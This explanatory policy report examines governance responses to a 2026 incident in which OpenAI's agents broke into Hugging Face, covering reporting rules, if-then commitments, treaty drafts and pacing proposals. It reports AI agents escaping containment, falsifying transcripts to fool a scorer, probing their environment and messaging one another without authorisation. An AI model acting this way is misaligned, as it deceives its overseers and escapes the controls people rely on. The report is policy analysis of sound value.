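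The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's introduction to the brief, says only that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. The panel also refused to treat the lack of an estimate as evidence of safety. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting, but made no recommendations. It pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

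The three conditions are a useful checklist, but each is a matter of degree. Agents that can break into a well-defended company may not be able to survive a determined attempt to shut them down, and the goal of passing a test is less dangerous than the goal of staying in operation. All three conditions can therefore be present without a loss of control, as they were in July.

In its press release, the panel went further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The intrusion alone does not support such a broad claim, because some of the safeguards were switched off, so it was not a full test of the best ones available. According to OpenAI's technical report, the protections on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement, made afterwards.

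Some panel members wanted calmer public language. At the launch, a journalist asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people talk about AI as if it will either kill everyone or hardly matter. Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about. None of the three disputed the brief's findings.

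### Bad training or bad security?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who were not on the panel, think its explanation of the intrusion is wrong. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it, and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery and gave too little attention to legal liability.

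Tucker and colleagues also object to describing agents as if they had human motives. The panel said that words such as "cheat" and "goal" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group. Tucker and colleagues regard an agent's written reasoning as merely text that is plausible given the agent's training and situation. If they are right, METR's findings about motive are less reliable than its findings about what the agents did. Still, text that regularly precedes an attack can be a useful warning signal even if it doesn't reveal a motive.

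If poor security was the whole problem, fixing the flaws should end such incidents, but agents will keep finding new ways around restrictions if training also teaches them to look. The agents' quick return in July fits the second explanation, though a critic can reply that OpenAI left the shared server in place and repaired it too narrowly.

OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the experimental model provides stronger evidence that training played a part. The company found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the probing. The similar break-ins at Anthropic also make it less likely that one badly configured server explains everything.

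Both explanations can be true, as at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck and the operators also misread the situation. The panel accepts that security failed, and better isolation would probably have prevented this attack whatever the agents had learned in training. The disagreement matters mostly for what governments do next. Liability law gives a company a reason to secure its test environment, but a court can award damages only after harm has occurred, which would be too late for an irreversible loss of control.

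### What followed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company isolated the experimental model, restricted internet access in its research systems and began using more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. On 3 August, the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. According to Digital Spirits, the attorneys general accused OpenAI of acting without "reasonable controls or oversight" and cited press reports of warning signs inside the company before the intrusion.

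Other warnings had attracted much less attention. Digital Spirits points out that Anthropic had reported in April that a model escaped its sandbox and posted on public web pages without instructions. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The essay suggests that the July incident stood out partly because the AI companies stressed its importance, whereas Anthropic reported the earlier escape deep in a 244-page document. Another likely reason is that the victim was an outside company that had already disclosed the attack. If either explanation is right, the warnings that reach governments depend heavily on what companies choose to publicise.

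In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a way to collect such signals. Each week, a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation and ask what the government should do if it were true. One White House official would receive the assessment and could order more tests or an emergency response. Easterly thinks this would need no new law.

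The case for the council relies on disasters that followed ignored warnings, including the attacks of September 2001, the Challenger explosion and Fukushima. This is the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings identified, because the examples leave out warnings that no disaster followed. A council that looks for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week will raise many false alarms. That is acceptable if its usual response is another test, but if it often called for drastic action, officials would soon ignore it. Its assessments would also be classified, so they would be of little use to other countries unless the United States shared them, for example through the incident channel it announced with China in September.

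Others have proposed more systematic records. METR wants companies to log every such incident and to let independent researchers conduct or review investigations of the worst ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control), and uses the Hugging Face intrusion as its first piece of evidence.

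### Would existing rules flag such an incident?

Some laws already require AI companies to report serious incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such rules would catch the incidents they are meant for. The study predates the disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, but its findings apply closely to the intrusion.

The main weakness they found is that most rules apply only after harm has happened. Under the European Union's AI Act, all four kinds of "serious incident" involve actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, sets thresholds that the intrusion fell far below, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

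Gomez and colleagues found that only one reporting trigger in either law clearly applies without confirmed harm. It is in SB 53 and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts, but a lawyer could argue that they were trying to fool a scorer rather than the company. The law also excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, and it is debatable whether that exclusion covers a test of hacking. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required a report, even though OpenAI described the event as a warning to the world.

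Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria of their own, which lead to one of three results: escalate the incident internationally, alert other governments, or discard it. Two of the criteria would have helped here:

- Some events require escalation before anyone knows of any harm, including a developer's loss of control over its model. This copies the health rules under which a single case of smallpox requires notification.
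- Incidents with the same root cause count together. OpenAI's staff dealt with the events of May, June and early July largely as separate problems, and each looked manageable. Together they showed agents repeatedly escaping through the same server.

The intrusion would probably have led to at least an alert under these criteria, because the criteria also cover near misses that reveal a weakness other companies may share. Whether it would have been escalated depends on what counts as losing control. When Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten earlier incidents, five led to escalation, but a case of an autonomous agent acting against its developers' intentions led only to an alert. All ten were known incidents, so the exercise could show which incidents the criteria miss, but not how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary use.

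For harms that build up gradually, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI company could do the same with misbehaviour during training. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training, so a limit on the rate of such messages might have triggered an alarm before the attack. However, OpenAI found this with monitors it had improved using lessons from the attack, and its earlier monitors might have missed the rise.

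A trigger works only if the information reaches the person who has to apply it. Under the health regulations, a government has 24 hours to report an outbreak, but that period starts only after it has assessed the event. A similar rule for AI would have depended on OpenAI's responders, who assessed the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

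## AI agreements that take effect when a threshold is reached

Governments and companies can avoid some of the delays seen in July 2026 by deciding in advance how they will respond to a warning. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a named measure if a named capability or risk appears. People who disagree about how close a danger is can all accept such a promise, because it requires little of them unless the danger arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Their slowness does less harm if legislators write the response before anyone needs it.

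### One commitment, taken apart

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one of the most drastic of these promises, which concerns AI that takes over the work of improving AI.

| Part | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI research that runs without human researchers |
| Test | Either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
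| Margin for error | No number; the first test is meant to give earlier warning than the second |
| Measure | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Who decides | An internal safety group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule it |

The second test would give a late warning, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce fifteen months' worth of progress before the halt began. The pandemic bonds' 12-week waiting period had a similar flaw. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate concerns another company and another baseline, but it suggests that AI research could speed up a great deal more without reaching this threshold. The first test could give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't specify what score an agent would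 need to pass it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework handles the margin more explicitly. Below each critical capability level it sets an alert threshold, which should show that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. How far below depends on how fast models improve, how long the safeguards take to build and how wrong the measurement could be:

alert level = critical level ÷ (2^(months needed ÷ doubling time) × measurement error)

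Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), and the safeguards take six months to build. ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's data suggested that horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. To allow for both that error and the build time, the alert should sound at about 23 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or at about 40 hours if they double every seven months. The best public models have already passed 23 hours but not 40. A company therefore needs a forecast of its own progress to set a sensible alert.

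In both frameworks the company designs the test, runs it and judges the result, as DuPont did with its promise about CFCs. The company can also rewrite its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, and argued that stopping by itself would not help if competitors continued. An if-then commitment by one company is weakest when the condition is about to be met, because that is when keeping it starts to hurt the company's business.

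### From Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies made similar promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. They promised to name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

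The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. The Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect their duties under the Act, whether or not they have signed the Code.

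The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a developer to define measurable risk tiers, normally in terms of capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and later improvements, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The Code is also one of the few rules in any field that require those creating a danger to forecast when it will arrive. Under Measure 1.1, developers must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

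The requirement has limits. Developers send the full document to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary, so outsiders may be unable to score the forecasts. A developer also has to review its framework only once a year unless something important changes, and at METR's latest growth rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in that time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that explains which thresholds they use to recognise a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. They must follow this framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a forecast of when a model will reach them. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and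 the reasons for the change within 30 days.

### What a threshold can measure

| Threshold | How early it works | How verifiable it is | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Fairly easy while training needs thousands of specialised chips | Better algorithms, hidden chips, splitting up a training run |
| Capability | After at least part of the training, ideally before use | Needs access to the model and a good test | Weak testing, or a model that behaves differently in tests |
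| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Good for public events, poor for events inside a company | Not looking, or not reporting |
| Estimated risk | In principle, before anything is built | Poor, since experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold | Choosing convenient assumptions or forecasters |

Compute is the only one of the four that an inspector can measure without judging what an AI system might do, but it is also the poorest guide to danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could after about two years match one that needs 10^25 today. A fixed legal threshold would by then permit models that would take about ten times as much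 compute to train today.

The thresholds can work in sequence. A compute threshold can identify the developers that must run tests, as it does in Europe and California, and a capability threshold can then determine what they must do. Incidents can show that both thresholds were too loose. Even then, no one would know where the real danger begins. In the laboratory games, groups stopped cooperating when they knew too little about where the natural threshold lay. A treaty can set an exact threshold instead, but countries will keep to it only if they trust one another to enforce it.

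### What AI researchers think of red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that parties agree nobody may reach or allow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on whether to draw red lines around it.

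Their main objection is what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Everyone can agree to forbid uncontrolled self-improvement, but nobody can measure it. Benchmark scores can be measured, but a harmless model might score above the threshold and a dangerous one below it.

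METR's time horizon measure can give very different results depending on the tasks used. Suppose governments had agreed that companies must stop once models reached a horizon of eight hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours. On OpenAI's own research work, the company's success rates suggest a horizon of roughly three hours. The treaty would have to specify which measurement to use, because that choice would decide whether companies had to stop.

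The researchers also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One at a leading AI company called verification "a nightmare", and others feared that it would require unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line would be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be useful. A former company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule can be wrong in many cases and still be valuable between rivals, because each can see whether the other has broken it.

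Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. One reason is that companies may not release their most capable models. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. A red line that applies at release would miss models kept for internal use. But reporting alone doesn't commit anyone to act on the reports. That was the weak point in July 2026, when OpenAI's staff had the alert and let the test run.

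Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, and a single author developed the categories for analysing their answers. The interviews took place before METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some participants may have changed their views since.

### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

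The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring. The limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that used four to five times the permitted compute. People could keep using existing models. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or efficient, since better algorithms would otherwise make the cap useless within a few years.

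In this design, the limits take effect when the treaty does, rather than when a dangerous capability appears. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop well short of any plausible threshold. They still rely on other forecasts, citing estimates of around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research.

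The argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. Halting AI progress, possibly for decades, is an expensive precaution, and the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Scher and colleagues reply that societies impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other hazards for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. That is a fair argument for caution if the risk is 10%, but it doesn't help a government judge whether that estimate is right.

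To verify compliance, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move large clusters into monitored facilities. The limit for unmonitored clusters is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their maximum speed, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. They would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in two weeks, so chip limits alone can't stop someone from secretly training a smaller model.

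Banned research is harder to detect than a building full of chips. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they admit that a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice.

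Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. But an Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent checks with their intelligence services. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

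In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This process is faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but it gives two countries a veto that no party to the Protocol has.

The treaty has no end date. Conditions for lifting the limits might include years of successful safety research, an established consensus that its methods work, and a single AI project under global supervision. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence.

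Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are guesses, that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and that it would give up benefits of AI as well as the American lead. They also acknowledge that an authoritarian government could use the treaty's surveillance powers, although they think an unrestrained race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They warn that the treaty has to come into force before dangerous models exist. Once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close.

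### A treaty designed around its end

Scher and colleagues say little about who would decide that their conditions had been met. Finke takes up that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026). Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute cap, and asks when they should raise it.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines success and ends when the parties achieve it. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still dispute whether it had the right to.

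The parties face the specification problem again when they want to lift a limit. Finke grades possible conditions for doing so by how accurately they reflect the risk and how easily the parties could verify them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not measure safety. Progress in safety research reflects the risk most accurately but is harder to verify. Finke illustrates this with a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Parties that relied on the first result would have lifted their limits too soon.

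An absence of incidents is an even weaker sign. It shows that restricted models behave well, which is poor evidence about unrestricted ones. A country that wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke recommends putting the limits in place first and writing the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. The model is the Vienna Convention, under which governments studied the ozone layer before agreeing on limits, but Finke's limits would apply from the start.

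| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Limits start | When the treaty takes effect | When the treaty takes effect |
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| Conditions for relaxing limits | Sketched in advance | Proposed by a new organisation during the 5 years |
| Notice for leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty on leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters | None specified |

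The four-month notice period is based on a forecast of how long construction would take. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members need to be free to respond within that time. If construction gets faster, the notice period will be too long. If members could monitor or prevent such projects, the period could be longer. Finke would abolish the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

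Finke relies on the methods that Scher and others proposed for checking the cap itself, but assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also acknowledges that a compute cap slows AI without stopping it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model trained at the cap in the fifth year could match one that would have needed 243 times the cap at the start.

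Another weakness of Finke's plan is that the treaty ends after five years unless the parties accept the conditions or agree to an extension, so a country that wants the limits to end only has to refuse both. The longer treaty has the opposite problem, because either the United States or China could keep its limits in place forever by vetoing any change.

### Who could act

Both designs depend on a few companies, because only they can afford the thousands of specialised chips needed to train the most advanced models. These companies also hold most of the evidence about what the models can do, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of what it had seen. They can slow down without a law, but each fears that its competitors would overtake it, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing on a common pace.

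The American government has power over most of these companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. A pause by the United States alone would therefore gain little time, but an agreement with China could gain enough to negotiate with everyone else.

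Other states have fewer AI companies, but some of them partly control the supply of chips or access to markets. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining an agreement, as it does for nuclear material. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. States with none of these advantages would share the danger but have little say. Under the draft treaty, they could propose amendments but not vote on them.

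### Proposals to slow the leading companies

Pressure for an agreement has come partly from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked for the tools to be developed before deciding when to use them, so people with very different forecasts could sign it.

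In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to slow down, citing the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face intrusion. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei gives no probability or method, so this is an informed person's worry and is hard to score. But the forecast has a date, so by September 2027 people will be able to see whether models have such abilities.

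The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

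The first joint result was a voluntary written agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

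In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning such promises into law. The outline has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without people in control.
5. The government can slow the most advanced development, and block training that is too risky.

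The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would slow progress more as research accelerates, so nobody would have to forecast when the acceleration will happen. If a new generation takes six months, a 75-day wait extends the cycle to eight and a half months and slows progress by about 30%. If AI cuts the work to two months, the same wait slows progress by more than half. However, companies could still produce four to six generations a year if the work took no time at all. "Much stronger" also needs a definition, which raises the specification problem again.

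Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable way to address the risk of losing control. They disagree about whether researchers can make AI safe while it keeps advancing. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good subjects for safety research. Scher and colleagues think this work might take decades and needs to be finished before anyone builds the systems they worry about.

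David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, opposes the plan. He called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic, although OpenAI also wants to pace development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

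Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since testing and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong. DuPont wanted limits on CFCs partly so that foreign competitors would face them too, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Legislators could reduce the burden on small developers by exempting them, as SB 53 largely does. Liability, which Sacks prefers, would come too late for an irreversible loss of control.

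Three major AI proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
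| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The third comes closest to Amodei's plan, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei fears a destructive swarm.

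### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House included the channel in a fact sheet, which Amodei's November essay refers to. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

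These commitments differ greatly in how much anyone can rely on them:

| Commitment | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Written law | Binding in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Written and voluntary | Supports binding duties under the AI Act |
| Seoul commitments | Written and voluntary | None |
| White House accord | Written and voluntary | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by the US government, the channel in writing | No treaty |
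| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken by Trump | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken by Bessent | None |

Spoken commitments can still matter. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments then put this in writing. But when a spoken promise lacks details, neither side can show that the other has broken it. None of the items between the United States and China is an if-then commitment, because no published text ties a measure to a threshold.

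The incident channel matches an early step in Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with hotlines and information exchanges and limits training only several stages later. They present this sequence as one possible path, modelled on how arms control developed. Arms control negotiations took years, and the weapons changed much more slowly in that time than AI does now.

A channel between governments also depends on how quickly companies supply information. Even if the channel had existed in July 2026, American officials could not have told China where the attack on Hugging Face came from until 20 July, when OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.
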